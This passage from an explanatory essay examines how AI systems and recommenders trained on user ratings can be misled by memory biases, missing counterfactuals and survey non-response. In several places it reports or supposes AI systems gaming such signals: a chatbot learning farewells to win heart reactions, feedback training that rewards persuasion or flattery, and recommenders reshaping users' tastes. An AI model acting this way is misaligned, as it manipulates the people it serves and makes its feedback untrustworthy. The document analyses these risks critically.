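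Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, developed a method that needs no rewrite. The model answers a question, the user replies, and the researchers then give the model the same question again with the user's reply added as a hint. They don't ask for a new answer. They check how likely the model would now be to produce each token of its *original* answer. For token $y_i$, given the conversation $x$, the user's reply $o$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<i}$, the training signal is

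$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the token. If the hint makes a token more likely, $A_i$ is positive and training reinforces the token. If the hint makes it less likely, training discourages it. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, and the model replies "YES, water is wet". The user complains that they wanted only yes or no. With that complaint as a hint, the extra words become less likely. If the probability of one of them fell from 0.5 to 0.05, its signal would be log 0.1, or about −2.3.

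Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, on 14,000 WildChat conversations that contained signs of feedback. The share of explicit instructions it followed on one test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, where another AI model judges its answers, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, didn't change. When the model was trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, the first two gains were smaller and its performance on hard maths and coding questions fell slightly.

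Kleine Buening and colleagues call the model's behaviour with the hint its "hindsight policy", but this hindsight differs from the kind in RLHS. In RLHS, it comes from a world model that hasn't seen the conversation and so can contradict what the chatbot told the shopper. In their method, it comes from the next message, written by a user who has just read the chatbot's answer. A shopper who believes the false claim about 8K might write "Great, I'll take option A", and the method would probably reinforce the claim. A shopper who has lost interest in 8K might write "You're right, I don't need it", which would probably reinforce the persuasion.

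The researchers show that their method maximises the user's hidden reward under the idealised assumptions that users tend to write the messages that serve them best and that the model draws exactly the right conclusions from each message. But this reward reflects what the user wants after reading the answer, so the proof offers no protection against answers that change what the user wants.

In another of their experiments, a simulated user preferred short, casual answers for 250 exchanges and then preferred detailed, professional ones. The model quickly reversed what it had learned. This is useful when people change their minds for their own reasons. The researchers imposed this switch, but the model would have adapted in the same way if its own answers had caused it, because the training signal doesn't depend on why a user's preference changed. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that follow-ups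 may reward "evasive, misleading, or policy-violating responses" and that the method can't distinguish good signals from bad ones by itself. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives examples of users responding positively when a model broke its own rules, and reports mixed results from training on users' complaints.

The method learns nothing from users who never write back, just as RLHS learns nothing new from people who buy nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues left out about 6,000 of the 20,000 conversations in their filtered collection because these had no follow-up. Some of those users may have been satisfied, and others may have given up or left misinformed.

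Waiting longer for the reply can help if the user spends the time finding out whether the work was any good. Jackson and colleagues, who train Cursor's coding model on users' responses, usually get feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. They expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as their model takes on longer tasks, because users will be judging finished work. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that learns from users' replies, program output and changes on the screen. If an agent's code crashes, the error message will be the same however confidently the agent described the code to the user. Advice about a career or a marriage produces no error message, so such a system would have to rely on the user's reply.

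## How later ratings differ from the experience and its results

A user who reports on a chatbot's help relies on a memory of what happened and a guess at what would have happened without it. Either can be wrong even if the chatbot told no lies and the user's values haven't changed. Psychologists have studied memory errors most closely with pain, because people can report pain while they feel it, and researchers can compare those reports with what the same people say later.

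### Cold water and colonoscopies

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, the water stayed at 14°C for 60 seconds. The long trial, done with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and continued for 30 more while the researchers warmed the water to about 15°C without telling the student. Most students found the last 30 seconds less unpleasant, but still unpleasant. Some did the short trial first and others the long one. Each student expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat.

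Of the 32 students, 22 chose the long trial. The students had turned a dial throughout to show their discomfort, and after 60 seconds the average readings were nearly the same in both trials, 8.4 and 8.3 out of 14. The long trial therefore contained all the pain of the short one and more. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points in the extra half-minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11. In a repeat without the dial, 24 of 37 students also chose the long trial, so the dial wasn't responsible for the preference.

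Most of the students remembered which trial was longer but didn't use that knowledge. On average, they said that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. One student, after comparing the two lengths, muttered that his choice "doesn't seem to make much sense". Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that any of these students, offered a dry towel after 60 seconds, would have turned it down to keep a hand in slowly warming water.

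Ten years later, *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reported a trial of the same idea with 682 hospital patients. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, and the last part can hurt. For a random half of the patients, the doctor left the tip of the camera resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before taking it out. This had no medical purpose, and patients didn't know which group they were in.

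| | Standard ending | Extended ending |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain, out of 10 | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| Pain in the last three minutes, out of 10 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Discomfort of the whole procedure as patients remembered it, out of 10 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| Patients who had another colonoscopy in the next five years or so | 48% | 53% |

The difference in memory is fairly solid, but the difference in return visits could easily be due to chance. It became statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for whether patients had had a colonoscopy before, why they were having this one, and what the doctor found. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* (Armitage, 2025) reports the higher return rate as significant without mentioning the adjustment. Most of the effect was among patients who had few such reasons to come back. Of these patients, 43% returned after the extended ending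 and 32% after the standard one.

The trial is also weaker evidence than the cold-water experiment that people will accept *more* pain for a better ending. The extended procedures lasted only about a minute longer on average, and the patients who had them happened to have slightly less pain earlier on. Multiplying average pain by average length gives similar totals, roughly 97 for the extended group and 99 for the standard group.

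### The worst moment and the last

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, separate two things that a person might mean by how good an experience was. Experienced utility is the quality of the experience summed over its moments as the person lives them. Remembered utility is the quality the person assigns to it when looking back. If $u(t)$ is how good or bad the experience is at time $t$, and the experience lasts until time $T$, then the two are roughly

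$$\text{experienced} = \int_0^T u(t)\,dt \qquad\qquad \text{remembered} \approx \frac{u_{\text{peak}} + u_{\text{end}}}{2}$$

where $u_{\text{peak}}$ is the most intense moment and $u_{\text{end}}$ the last one. The second formula is the peak-end rule. Length appears in the first formula but not in the second, and psychologists call people's tendency to ignore it "duration neglect".

The second formula summarises how people evaluate experiences, while the first is a claim about how they should. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin derive the first from a few assumptions: adding a neutral stretch to an experience doesn't change its overall value, making any moment better never makes the whole worse, and replacing one part with a better part improves the whole. Anyone who accepts these has to evaluate experiences by a sum over time, perhaps after rescaling the scores for single moments. Under such a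 sum, adding a purely unpleasant stretch can never improve an experience.

Kahneman and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people's ratings broke this rule. Participants saw a series of discomfort scores, supposedly reported every five minutes by someone going through something unpleasant. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than the series 2, 5, 8, even though the only difference was five more minutes of discomfort.

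| Discomfort | Total | Average | Average of worst and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 15 | 5 | 8 |
| 2, 5, 8, 4 | 19 | 4.75 | 6 |

Suppose a machine performs the procedure and is rewarded for a low remembered score, shown in the last column. It could stop after 2, 5, 8, but it does better by continuing at 4. Continuing at 4 for five periods instead of one doesn't reduce its reward, because the remembered score is still 6, but the total rises from 19 to 35. If it can finish at 1, the remembered score drops to 4.5, however long it takes to get there.

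The machine would also give painkillers at the wrong time. Suppose it has one dose for the series 2, 5, 8, 4, which could either remove the 5 entirely or lower the final 4 to 2. Removing the 5 would spare the patient more pain but leave the remembered score at 6. The machine would ease the ending instead, because that lowers the remembered score to 5.

Some of what the machine would do is good for the patient. It would try to reduce the worst pain, as a good doctor would. If it could choose the order, it would choose pain levels of 8, 5, 2 over 2, 5, 8, which involves the same amount of pain and leaves a better memory. The rating is a poor guide when the machine can make the ending milder only by making the procedure longer, or when effort spent on the ending leaves less for the rest of the procedure.

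Asking an observer instead of the patient wouldn't solve this problem. In an earlier colonoscopy study, the doctor's and nurse's ratings of each patient's overall discomfort also depended on the worst and final moments and not on length. Comparing options side by side does help. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin report that people almost always choose the less painful option when they compare descriptions of a short episode and a longer version of it, although most get it wrong when they judge a series of episodes one at a time. They also suggest asking people separately how long an episode lasted and how bad it was on average, then combining the answers. That would make it harder to improve a procedure's rating by prolonging it, but someone would still have to remember the average correctly.

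### How large the effect is

*All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022), the largest review of this evidence, combined 174 results. The peak-end score correlated at 0.58 with people's later evaluations and accounted for about a third of the variation in them. The length of the experience had essentially no effect.

But the plain average of all the moments predicted later evaluations about as well as the peak-end score. In the colonoscopy trial, too, remembered discomfort correlated more strongly with average pain (0.56) than with the worst pain (0.44) or the final pain (0.33). Perhaps people remember more of the middle than the peak-end rule implies.

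An average also doesn't account for length. In the table above, the longer series has the lower average as well as the better ending. A machine rewarded for a low average would still prolong the procedure whenever it could add time that was milder than the average so far, though it would at least have a reason to relieve pain in the middle.

How well the rule holds also depends on the experience. Mah and Bernstein (2019) repeated a study of small, simple pleasures and, unlike the original researchers, found little sign of the rule in either children or adults. *Mental effort and discomfort* describes an experiment in which people's memory of how much effort a demanding mental task took depended on the average, the peak and the end, but the total effort they had reported during the task didn't predict it.

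Studies of everyday life have found mixed results. In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025), 1,889 people across four studies reported their well-being repeatedly and later judged the whole period. The best or worst moments and the most recent ones had too much influence on the later judgments, but the size of this effect depended on the question's wording. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites a study of ordinary days in three countries, in which people mostly judged a day by its time-weighted average and largely ignored how it ended.

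The same paper cites evidence that peaks and endings lose their influence on a rating between three and seven weeks after the event, as people start to rely on what they know about events of that kind. So an agent would gain most from a good ending if the rating comes soon afterwards, as a thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer does. Waiting a month might reduce that problem, but the rating would also reflect less of what this particular agent did.

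We can't infer much about conversations from these findings. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin point out that the experiments they review used short episodes that people experienced passively, and that none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Someone talking to a chatbot takes an active part and can leave at any time.

The clearest case of a chatbot learning to exploit endings comes from Han and colleagues at Meta, who trained a model that said goodbye more often to earn heart reactions. This didn't depend on users' memory of the conversation, because the model had only learned when people give ratings. The heart reactions don't show whether a warm farewell also makes users forget twenty minutes of bad advice. A developer could test that by giving people the same conversation with different endings and asking them to rate the whole conversation.

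### Whether the memory is what counts

There is a respectable case for taking remembered utility seriously, even though it seems to be an inaccurate record of experience. Kahneman and Riis (2005), in *Living, and thinking about it*, observe that nearly all the moments we live through vanish, and that "memories are what we get to keep from our experience". People care a great deal about the story of their lives, which they can only tell from memory.

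Memories also guide choices. Kahneman and Riis cite a study of vacations in which people's wish to repeat a trip depended on how much they remembered enjoying it, and how much they had enjoyed it at the time made no further difference. Redelmeier and colleagues make a similar argument about screening for bowel cancer, which works only if patients come back. Patients who remember the examination as horrible might not. Few people would object to an extra minute of mild discomfort if it brought someone back for an examination that caught a tumour.

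The argument from lasting memories can be answered by counting each act of remembering as an experience, which can itself be pleasant or unpleasant. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin allow for this. One of their examples of an outcome is a safari in Kenya together with the slide shows and storytelling that follow it. A memory that upsets someone every week for a year can therefore count heavily in the total, but it is added to the original experience and doesn't replace it. Kahneman and Riis imagine a music lover who listens happily to a long symphony until a scratch near the end of the disc makes a shocking noise. People say that this "ruined the whole experience", but the listener still had half an hour of pleasure.

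Memory is a useful guide to choices if it leads to good ones. The cold-water students relied on their memories and chose 30 more seconds of pain. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin give the extreme example of a man whose amnesia is so severe that he can't remember which of his two toasters gives him an electric shock. He is indifferent between them every morning, but nobody would conclude that both are equally good for him. They also suspect that duration neglect helps to explain why some addicts don't regret their addiction, because short periods of intense pleasure may outweigh long periods of mild misery in memory.

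In the colonoscopy case, the benefit comes from the screening. A clinic rewarded for how pleasantly patients remembered a procedure would have just as much reason to improve their memories of one that nobody needed. So the medical argument supports making people remember something more kindly only if someone has already decided, on other grounds, that it is useful.

Broome (1996), in *More pain or less?*, asks whether doctors should prolong pain in this way if it would make patients judge the whole episode less bad. Kahneman and colleagues expect that few patients would consent in advance to extra pain just to improve a future memory. Yet most patients who had been through both versions would choose the longer one, and we normally give more weight to a choice based on experience than to one based on a description. But here the experienced choice comes from a faulty way of adding up the pain,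 and Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should take priority.

Armitage thinks that doctors shouldn't prolong the end of a procedure without telling patients, because most people would want to know about extra pain with no immediate medical benefit. Telling them might spoil the effect on memory, though nobody seems to have tested this. Armitage also notes that reducing the worst pain may improve the memory more than prolonging the end would. Reducing the worst pain seems better either way, since it is hard to imagine a patient objecting.

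Adding up the moments also has limits. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin propose it only for cases where someone has already judged that pleasure and pain are what matter. That judgment is plausible for a colonoscopy but not for writing a novel. The two measures can also differ over a whole life. Kahneman and Riis report that in a survey of 1,018 working women in Texas, income had a correlation of 0.20 with life satisfaction but only 0.05 with how much the women had enjoyed the previous day. Kahneman had once treated satisfaction as just a flawed measure of happiness, but he and Riis no longer do, and they recommend measuring the two separately.

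Both later ratings and moment-by-moment scores carry risks when used to judge an AI agent. Scoring every moment as it happens would stop the agent from raising its score by making the ending milder. But this is close to the real-time reward in Carroll and colleagues' model, where, given enough time, the system did best by turning Bob into someone who enjoyed conspiracy content.

### Rating something without a comparison

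Even people with perfect memories wouldn't know what would have happened otherwise. Someone who takes a course from one professor can say whether the lectures were clear and whether they passed, but they can only guess how they would have done with another professor.

In *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, Carrell and West (2010) compared how students did under different professors, which students can't do when they rate their own. They used data from the US Air Force Academy, which randomly assigns students to professors for required courses, gives everyone in a course the same exams, and then requires more advanced courses in the same subjects. Professors whose students did well in the current course got better ratings, but those students tended to do worse in the later courses. Professors who prepared their students better for later courses tended to get lower ratings.

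The students rated the course after it had ended, and their ratings tracked what they could see, which was how much they had gained on the current exam. They hadn't yet taken the later courses that the first one was partly meant to prepare them for. A professor whose pay depended on these ratings would benefit from teaching for the exam, and might sincerely believe, based on the ratings, that this was good teaching.

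An AI tutor can create the same problem by making practice too easy. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students maths practice with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, a version that gave hints designed by teachers, or no AI. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with no AI, and students with the hints scored 127% higher. All the students then took an exam without help. Compared with students who had practised without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower, and those who had used the hints scored about the same.

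Students who used the ordinary chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those who got hints thought they had done better on the exam than other students when they hadn't. Both groups had just been getting a lot of answers right, which is normally a sign of learning. Training the chatbot on these students' opinions wouldn't have taught it to stop giving away answers. An exam result alone wouldn't have corrected their opinions either, because a student who scores 60 can't tell that they might have scored 70.

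### Programmers who thought they were faster

Adults judging their own trade can make this mistake too. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, mostly bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each would take. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task.

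The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Among outside experts, economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts a 38% cut.

Doing the work hardly changed the programmers' minds, perhaps because nobody in the trial did the same task both with and without AI, so no single task could prove a programmer wrong. The researchers could see the difference only by comparing many tasks randomly assigned to two groups. The programmers misjudged how long the work took, which is a somewhat different error from that of the cold-water students, who mostly knew which trial was longer but ignored it.

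Programmers who believe a tool saves them a fifth of their time will presumably rate it well. Their ratings would be sincere, and the tool wouldn't have to flatter them or change what they want to get those ratings. A coding assistant trained on such ratings could improve its score by making work *feel* quick, whether or not it was.

The slowdown result is out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet on large projects they knew very well, and Becker and colleagues warned at the time that later models might speed up the same people on the same work. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten returning programmers (plausible range 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the 47 new recruits (15% less to 9% more).

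METR thinks both figures probably understate the benefit. A growing number of programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged people from taking part. Some programmers worked on other things while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

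METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. The new figures also don't show whether programmers still overestimate the benefit. The simplest way to find out what people would have done without a tool is to take it away from a random half of them, but this gets harder the more they like the tool, because some refuse to give it up. Those who refuse may be right about how much it helps, or they may be overestimating it, as the equally confident first group did.

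Even programmers who accurately estimate their own speed can miss extra work and problems that fall on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites monitoring data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individuals were getting more done, but the time their colleagues spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. The data don't come from an experiment, so AI may not have caused all of these changes. But a programmer who rates an assistant when the task is finished usually does so before hearing from the colleague who has to check the code.

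## Satisfaction surveys on video and social media platforms

Video platforms survey people even sooner, asking viewers whether they liked a clip while they are still watching it or just after it ends. A single answer has very little effect, but the platform trains a model on all the answers and uses its predictions to choose videos for everyone, including the large majority who have never answered a survey.

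Platforms survey users because engagement, such as clicking, liking or watching, doesn't reliably show what people were glad to see. Someone can watch a video about a celebrity's illness to the end and wish they hadn't.

### From a few answers to everyone's feed

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, describe the basic method at Google. The platform asks users to rate an item from their recent history, and about 2% respond. A model learns to predict these ratings from information such as the user's favourite topics, the item's popularity and the time of day. It can then estimate how any user would rate any item. The ranking system combines this estimate with predictions of engagement to decide what to show.

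Ratings contain information that viewing time lacks. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) analysed more than two million rated interactions and found that people who had watched or read the same share of an item often rated it very differently. The team trained a recommender on a reward that combines engagement with predicted satisfaction. Suppose the reward is minutes watched multiplied by predicted satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten minutes of a video that scores 0.3 would earn 3, and six minutes of one that scores 0.8 would earn 4.8.

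YouTube lists survey responses among the signals behind its recommendations, and the most detailed account of how it pursues satisfaction comes from Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Learned Ranking Function*. YouTube's earlier ranking formula combined predictions of user behaviour using settings that engineers tuned by automated search. The Learned Ranking Function instead estimates how much satisfaction will follow if a user clicks a video, and orders the videos by

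$$\frac{p_{\text{click}}}{p_{\text{click}} + p_{\text{leave}}} \times R_{\text{lift}}$$

Here $p_{\text{click}}$ is the chance that a user looking at the video clicks it, and $p_{\text{leave}}$ is the chance that they abandon the list instead. $R_{\text{lift}}$ is how much more satisfaction the system expects from then on if they click than if they leave. Suppose a sensational video has a 30% chance of a click, a 10% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 2. Its score is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. A better video with a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of driving the user away and a lift of 4 scores 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the system ranks it first, even though the user is only a third as likely to click it.

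In live tests, the first version raised YouTube's measure of long-term satisfaction by 0.21%, with a plausible range of 0.04% to 0.38%. Adding the chance of a user leaving to the formula raised the measure by a further 0.66%. The system also has to keep several secondary objectives above set levels.

"Long-term" satisfaction here means only the sum of a user's satisfaction with each watch, with later watches counting for less. The system learns from the past few days of users' activity, and doesn't use their judgments looking back on, say, a month of YouTube. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is closer to real-time reward than to final reward, because the system scores each watch by the opinion the user would have at about that time.

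### Recent systems at Kuaishou and Meta

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. The system shows viewers the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" with the answers satisfied, dissatisfied and uncertain. The question appears on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers respond to fewer than 2% of those. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so in ordinary training the data on clicks and watch time would outweigh the answers.

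Li and colleagues' solution is to give the answers their own small part of the model. Training minimises the sum of three errors:

$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{satisfaction}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{alignment}}$$

The first term trains the main model to rank videos by users' behaviour. The second trains the separate part to predict which of two videos a user would call satisfying. The third adapts Direct Preference Optimization, a method from chatbot training, to push the main model towards ranking satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much the survey answers count relative to behaviour.

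Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey on Facebook's short videos that asks "To what extent does this video match your interests?" A small model predicts the answer from the main system's existing predictions, and the ranking formula uses the predicted answer to move videos up or down. Meta's previous rules for guessing users' interests were correct for 48.3% of the videos they identified as a match, and the new model was correct for 63.2%.

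*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, reports that Meta also tried asking people how likely they were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen. The system boosts a video if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76 and penalizes it if the chance is below 0.38.

| Survey | Live test | Change in users' opinions | Change in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuaishou, satisfaction | 7 days, two settings | "Satisfied" up 0.93% and 0.53%; "dissatisfied" down 0.65% and 1.13% | Watch time up 0.56% and 0.46% |
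| Facebook Reels, match with interests | Over 10 million users | High ratings up 5.4%; low ratings down 6.84% | Engagement up 5.2% |
| Meta, likelihood of returning | 14 days | "Not interested" feedback down 2.6% | Sessions per user up 0.03% |

These tests show that a ranking system can learn from very few survey answers and that users then give more favorable ones. But Kuaishou and Facebook Reels judged success partly by the same surveys that supplied the training data. OpenAI's test of its flattering GPT-4o update had the same weakness. Even so, other researchers have started to treat the survey answers as the standard. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) uses Kuaishou's questionnaire as an "approximate ground-truth" for measuring bias in other signals.

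The choice of question matters too. Bakhshi and colleagues compared their question about returning with two others, about whether a video matched the user's interests and whether it was worth their time. Adding answers to the question about returning raised the accuracy of predicting who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Adding answers to either of the other questions made no significant difference. The question about returning is therefore a good choice if the goal is to bring people back, but a user who can't stop watching could truthfully answer "very likely" after a video that wasn't worth their time.

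### What surveys add to clicks and viewing time

Most platforms keep their results private, but *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with 18 participants from seven major platforms and elsewhere, and collects the public evidence for what they said. Five of the seven platforms were already using surveys about individual items to rank content.

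One result supports the idea that surveys can favour better content. When Facebook added predicted answers to "is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. But the predictions are often poor. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with users' actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. Such predictions can improve averages over millions of views while being wrong about many individual users.

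Answers also depend heavily on wording. Workshop participants had found large differences between asking people whether they like a post and asking whether it is good for the world. On five-point scales, people rarely choose anything below 4, so YouTube has tried a scale that runs from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Former Facebook employees have said that the company picked "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That choice was probably benign, but a company that tries several wordings could also pick the one whose answers make it look good or suit its other goals.

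In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested from outside the company whether Twitter's engagement-based feed gives people what they say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of them, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it.

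Readers rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and hostility to the other political side, and left readers feeling worse about that side. Yet the algorithm kept people reading. Cunningham and colleagues cite data showing that users Twitter had assigned to a mostly chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

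Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but most of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

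Choosing tweets by survey answers gave people more of what they said they wanted, which apparently included insults aimed at their opponents. The researchers caution that they had only 20 tweets per person to choose from, about half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. Users might have preferred a polite tweet from the other side if there had been one. When a variant broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, users saw much less hostility to the other side and no more tweets from their own.

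### Few people answer

Low response rates are a problem because satisfied users answer more often, so the people who respond aren't typical. In a study by Christakopoulou and colleagues, the response rate rose from roughly 1% where average ratings were lowest to 3.5% where they were highest.

Suppose a platform sends a survey to 10,000 people who would rate a video 5 and 10,000 who would rate it 2. The true average is 3.5. If 3% of the first group and 1% of the second respond, the platform gets 300 fives and 100 twos, an average of 4.25.

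The standard correction is to weight each answer by one divided by the probability of getting it. Each rating of five then counts as 1/0.03, or about 33 people, and each rating of two as 1/0.01, or 100 people. Each group again counts as 10,000 people, and the average returns to 3.5. Christakopoulou and colleagues trained a second model to estimate these probabilities. In a live test, their correction reduced unsatisfying experiences, and the gains were larger among people who rarely respond.

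The correction depends on the model accurately predicting who is unlikely to answer. If two users look identical in the data but one ignores the survey because they are fed up, the model will treat the happy user's answer as typical of both. Christakopoulou and colleagues also capped the weights, accepting some bias to prevent a few very large weights from making the results unstable. Both of Meta's systems also weight survey answers and share the first limitation.

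Surveys can also leave out people who skip a video. Kuaishou asks its question only after someone has watched seven seconds or half the video, so a user who swipes away from a long video after two seconds isn't asked about it. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by also surveying people about videos they had skipped.

Randomised tests don't remove non-response bias. As *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) explains, people in an A/B test can still choose whether to answer a survey, and different kinds of people may answer under each version. If a new feed annoys some users so much that they start ignoring surveys, its average rating can go up.

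It is hard to measure how far off a survey is, because that requires estimating what the people who didn't respond think. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) did this for customer-service conversations by using a model to predict satisfaction from the transcripts. The predicted scores averaged 3.62 for the 537 conversations with a completed survey and 2.91 for the 8,343 without one. Customer service differs from a video feed, and the model's predictions may be wrong, but a company that relied only on the surveyed conversations would have thought its customers much happier than the transcripts suggest.

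### The feed has shaped the people who answer

Even if every user answers a platform's survey, its feed may have helped to form the tastes they report. Suppose a user arrives with a mild interest in cooking, politics and football, and the feed shows mostly football because it gets the most clicks. A year later, the user follows forty football accounts and no longer keeps up with cooking or politics. When Meta asks in a survey whether a football video matches their interests, they will correctly answer yes.

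Weighting the answers can't correct this, because it makes respondents resemble the platform's current users, all of whom the feed has influenced. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their study. People tend to follow accounts that the algorithm shows them, so over time the algorithm also affects the "chronological" feed used as the baseline.

A recommender that plans ahead could score higher by changing users' tastes. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), a Google paper that Wu and colleagues build on, tests its method on simulated users whose interests shift with what they consume, partly to study how the method learns to influence those interests. YouTube's $R_{\text{lift}}$ includes the satisfaction that follows a click, so a video would get credit for making someone easier to please over the next few days, just as it would for leading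 them to better videos. But the system learns from only a few days of activity, so it would probably miss most of the benefit of changing someone's tastes over a year.

There is little evidence that ranking changes people's broader attitudes much. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on hostility between political groups over periods of up to three months. Tastes in videos may shift more easily than political attitudes, but these experiments didn't measure that.

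### Dissatisfied users may have left

A platform's average rating can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose a platform has 100 users, and 60 would rate it 2 while 40 would rate it 5. The average is (60 × 2 + 40 × 5) / 100 = 3.2. If 50 of the dissatisfied users leave, the average rises to (10 × 2 + 40 × 5) / 50 = 4.4, even though the platform is no better for anyone who stayed.

Even if all 50 remaining users answered the survey, the average would still be 4.4. To account for the people who left, the platform would have to keep all 100 original users in its calculation. If it counted each person who left at their last score of 2, the average would still be 3.2.

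Adding scores up instead of averaging them helps in some cases. In this example, the total falls from 320 to 220, so a system that maximised it would do worse by driving people away. But the result depends on where the scale puts zero. If the platform counts only whether each user is satisfied, the total is 40 both before and after people leave. If it subtracts 3 from each score, so that dissatisfied users count as −1 and satisfied ones as 2, the total rises from 20 to 70. The platform can also raise its total by getting satisfied people to watch more, which brings back some of the problems of using engagement as the measure.

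The timing of some surveys excludes people who quit the platform. Cunningham and colleagues mention platforms that ask about a user's last session at the start of the next one, so someone who deletes the app after a bad session never sees the question.

Users leaving the platform probably doesn't explain the gains in the recent live tests. Kuaishou's measure of how much people kept using the app over seven days rose by about 0.04% in both settings, and Meta's sessions per user also rose slightly. However, these tests compared two feeds among people who were still on the platform when the test began, so they couldn't count users whom earlier feeds had driven away.

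### One video or months of use

Someone can be satisfied with each video they watch but unhappy with how much they watch. For example, they might rate each of eighty clips 4 out of 5 in one evening and still say at the end of the month that they wish they had gone to bed instead. Cunningham and colleagues call questions about a single post "item-level" surveys and questions about someone's overall experience or attitudes "user-level" surveys. The ranking systems at Kuaishou and Meta train on item-level answers because a platform can easily link an answer about one video to that video. It is much harder to tell which of several thousand videos worsened someone's experience over several months.

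There is little evidence on user-level answers, and most of it shows small effects or none. In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5% compared with a group that didn't get the change. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who got the change and a group that had gone six months without it. Instagram found that hiding the number of likes made people 2% less likely to report comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but didn't affect their well-being. In the tests Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, ranking changes typically moved such broad measures by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

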